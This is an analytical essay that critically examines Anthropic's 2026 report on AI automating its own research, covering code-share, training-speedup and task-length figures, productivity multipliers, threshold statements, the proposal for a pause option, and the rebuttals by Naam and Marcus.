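It helps to answer the fifth question before reading the document, because a reader who has already written down the embarrassing result is less likely to settle for whichever weakness the author chose to admit.

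Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, is a good document to practise on because it joins measurements to a policy argument. Most of it is about how much of the work of building AI is now done by Claude, the company's model. It ends by arguing that the world should be able to slow or pause AI development. The measurements and the argument are linked by *recursive self-improvement*, which Anthropic defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached that point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

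### Code, training speed and task length

Anthropic attributed to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Nobody outside the company can recount the lines, but a footnote carefully defines the figure. It covers only production code. People didn't write all of the remaining lines, because the tracking misses some of Claude's code and other software generates some lines.

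The share of code credited to Claude doesn't measure how much faster Anthropic works. If an engineer decides what to build, rejects three drafts and approves the fourth, Claude still gets credit for every line. Anthropic reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the productivity gain.

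A reader can check the two figures against each other. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and 800 in 2026. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the 800, the engineer wrote the other 160, which is more than they merged in 2024. The engineer would be writing fewer than 100 only if Claude's share exceeded 87.5%. The figures are compatible, since "more than 80%" could mean 90%, but the 80% alone doesn't show that engineers have stopped writing code.

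Anthropic also used two baselines for the eightfold figure, comparing current output with 2021–2025 in the introduction and with 2024 in the body. Output was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, eight times the 2024 level would be about 6.7 times the 2021–2025 average. The slip hardly affects the argument, but anyone quoting the introduction may repeat the wrong comparison.

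Thomas Kwa of METR, giving his own opinion and not his colleagues', used the eightfold figure to estimate how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers. A reader commented on his post that if coding took half of an engineer's time and each line still needed the same amount of other work, even instant coding could only double the output. An eightfold rise means the other work per line also shrank. Claude may be doing that work too, or engineers may be trying many more ideas in code without finding good ones more often.

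The second main figure comes from a test Anthropic repeats with every new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

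This is a fair comparison between models because the task stayed the same. Anthropic's description of Claude as "superhuman" at this kind of work is an interpretation. Anthropic didn't give the number of attempts, how long Claude took, or how far a person would get in a week. According to a footnote, the figure of 52 is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how inefficient the original program was. The Opus 4.6 system card equates about eight hours of expert work on its optimisation test with a 200-fold speedup, not a fourfold one.

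The third figure is the length of tasks that models "can reliably complete", which Anthropic said had been doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven months previously. But this is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds only half the time. Anthropic gave the 50% in a footnote and added that the trend looks the same at 80% reliability. Even if the growth rate is the same, the tasks are much shorter at 80%. METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon to be at least 16 hours at 50% and about three hours at 80%.

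Anthropic illustrated the trend with three models: Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at an hour and a half a year later, and Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a year after that. Three examples are too few to establish a trend, and here the result depends heavily on the value for Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic's value implies a slowdown, with a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every 4 months in the second. METR's table of January 2026 gave Sonnet 3.7 only 60 minutes, which makes the doubling times 3.1 and 3.3 months and nearly eliminates the slowdown.

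Anthropic then forecast that if the trend holds, AI could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a doubling every four months gives about 540 hours by December 2027, or more than 13 working weeks. A doubling every seven months still gives 106 hours, or over two and a half weeks, so the forecast depends on continued growth but not on the recent acceleration.

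### An embarrassing result in a footnote

Anthropic's argument depends on whether Claude can acquire research taste, the judgement to choose worthwhile problems and drop bad ideas. The most awkward result would be that Claude has worse judgement than Anthropic's researchers, and the document contains some evidence that it does.

Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. That copy preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. Anthropic explained in the main text that it had picked moments when the human choice could have been better. In a footnote, it reported a second set of 127 moments when the researcher's choice was already strong. In that set, the judging copy preferred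 the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

How often Claude would choose better in ordinary work depends on how often researchers go wrong, so neither percentage measures it. If researchers go wrong at one moment in ten, the two rates imply that Claude would choose better about 24% of the time. If they go wrong half the time, the figure rises to 42%. Anthropic deserves credit for printing the 20%, but a reader who looked only at the chart would miss it.

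Anthropic wrote that an automated Claude review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, but it didn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raises. It also gave no figures showing whether bugs or outages had become more common as its code output grew.

One of the highlighted quotations makes a stronger claim than the body text. Anthropic wrote in the body that its staff did not fully agree about the quality of Claude's code, though "many believe" it had roughly matched human code. The highlighted version omits the disagreement and states that the code "is roughly at parity today".

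### Five ways to be faster

After June, Anthropic published several more figures on AI's contribution to its research, and outsiders added others. Readers can easily mistake these figures for competing answers to the same question.

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 52 times | One small training program before and after Mythos Preview rewrote it |
| 12 times | Staff's estimates of their productivity with Anthropic's best internal model and without AI, October 2026 |
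| 8 times | Lines of code merged per engineer, 2026 against 2024 |
| 4 times | The median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with Mythos Preview and without AI, March 2026 |
| 1.9 times | The growth of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, after October 2025 against before |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the figure of 12 comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji reactions. The figure can be accurate even if the models improve only twice as fast, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still wait days for computing power.

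METR's estimate of 1.9, from its November assessment, is the closest to what is required for Anthropic's argument. METR gave a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a figure of 1.4 when models from all developers are included. The choice of starting point had mattered just as much in April. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* shows that Anthropic's trend sped up by a factor of 1.86 if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and by 4.28 if it began with Opus 4.6, the next model in that line.

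In September, Anthropic published an index of Claude's part in its AI research. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as having "led" 26% of the work in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The futurist Ramez Naam pointed out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, in the same data, Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks and completed none autonomously. A writer could therefore truthfully headline the index with 90%, 26% or zero.

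Anthropic's statements about its threshold for faster research need the most careful reading. The threshold is now AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The contents list of the August Risk Report includes an "updated threshold" for automated research, so February's verdict was on a different question, whether Claude could replace researchers. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two seemed "plausible". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

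The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September and found no sustained doubling due to AI. According to thezvi, it put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. This is compatible with METR's figure of 1.9 times, because METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and 80% of the extra 0.9 would raise the pace to only about 1.7 times.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in another system card that it did not consider its model Mythos 5.2 to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, it told investors that the company as a whole had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true, because Anthropic based the second on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The second statement is therefore partly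 a forecast, and "Anthropic's AI has doubled its rate of progress" would be a poor summary.

### The case for a pause button

In June, Anthropic said it wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI, and that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) has a headline saying that the company "urges a global pause", which is a different request. The Decoder came closer with "pause button", but it also reported in its headline that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code. That figure was a looser estimate by the company's leaders that included scripts and experiments.

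Anthropic also had commercial interests. It had submitted its draft prospectus three days earlier, and companies that read about an eightfold rise in code may want to buy Claude. In *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, Tom's Hardware suspected that Anthropic was marketing itself and making a case for more computing power. However, Anthropic's own footnotes weaken several of the productivity figures.

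The policy argument has three main steps. AI may become able to build its successors before institutions are ready, this could raise the risk of people losing control of it, and a pause that countries can verify would take a long time to arrange. None of these steps would change if Claude wrote 50% of the code instead of 80%. The training test matters little, because it shows skill at reaching a goal someone else set, and Anthropic already accepts that Claude is weaker at choosing goals.

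Anthropic noted that earlier arms control systems took decades to build, and wrote "We don't have that long." That claim depends on the trend in task length continuing and extending from well-defined tasks to research judgement. If progress stalled, governments would have more time, though they might still want the option of such a system in case progress resumed.

None of the three figures helps a reader judge how likely people are to lose control of AI, what the downsides of a pause would be, or whether a rival would cheat. Anthropic discussed cheating at length and named it as a major obstacle. It compared a coordinated pause with one company stopping alone, but not with narrower measures, such as a limit on how much AI-written code a developer may use without human review. Its remark that human review had become a bottleneck would support such a limit at least as well as it supports a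 pause.

### Two sceptics

The same questions apply to claims that the alarm is exaggerated. Naam argued that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That number comes from a model, so it depends on his assumptions about how quickly research gets harder.

Naam's most striking evidence is OpenAI's record of its internal research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. Naam estimated that they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes. He compared this with a benchmark figure of four hours, 16 times as long, and concluded that real AI research was at least ten times harder than benchmarks or forecasts suggested.

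The 86% is an observation, although only OpenAI can check it. Naam estimated the four hours from GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a general index, using a rule of thumb that five extra points double the task length. The two figures also define success differently. Nobody can step in during a benchmark run, whereas a researcher may take over a real task to save ten minutes, even if the model would have finished it. Naam admitted that the comparison wasn't like for like but thought the gap was too large for that to explain. He may be right, but he had no measurement of how much of the gap came from the different definitions.

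Naam included facts that fit poorly with his case, such as superhuman results in formal mathematics and forecasters' record of underestimating AI. He also linked to Tom Cunningham's guide to the many things people mean by recursive self-improvement. But according to Noahpinion, in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he argued that there was no sign yet of faster progress. Anthropic's April trend was such a sign, though a disputed one. METR's estimate, which came out after his essay, makes his claim harder to defend for Anthropic, but the evidence of faster progress is weaker for the industry as a whole. Noahpinion noted that METR used Anthropic's own index instead of the better-known public one.

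Gary Marcus replied to Anthropic within days in *No need to panic about Anthropic’s new blog*. He accused it of "a bait and switch", writing that it was trying to frighten people when it had shown only faster coding "entirely under human control". His account leaves out an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work and designed every experiment themselves. Marcus could have objected that people chose the problem and the scoring, and that the method didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, both of which Anthropic had disclosed.

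Marcus and Anthropic disagree partly because they use "recursive self-improvement" differently. Marcus used it for AI that helps people write code, which he said had already happened, while Anthropic used it for AI that builds its successor alone, which it said had not. They could agree on every fact about Claude and still appear to contradict each other. Although Marcus was sceptical about the evidence, he thought Anthropic's argument for slowing AI research should be considered.

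### Verdicts on single claims

The answers allow a verdict on each claim, but not on a whole document or its author.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 | Clearly defined, but only Anthropic can check it |
| Claude is superhuman at speeding up training code | Supported only for one small program |
| Models can reliably complete 12-hour tasks | Wrong as worded, because they succeed about half the time |
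| Anthropic urged a global pause | Wrong, because it asked for the option of one |
| AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest | Not established, because the measures differ |
| Anthropic showed only faster coding | Wrong, because it also described research experiments |

Adding these verdicts into a score would be a mistake. The muddled baseline for the eightfold figure and the word "reliably" are both errors, but only "reliably" could lead a business to trust an agent with work it will get wrong half the time.

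Even a careful reader can't tell from public documents whether Anthropic left out other tests of Claude's judgement, whether it sincerely wants a slowdown, or whether Claude will acquire research taste. Readers can also accept all of Anthropic's figures and still oppose a pause because of its downsides, or reject the figures and support a pause as a precaution.
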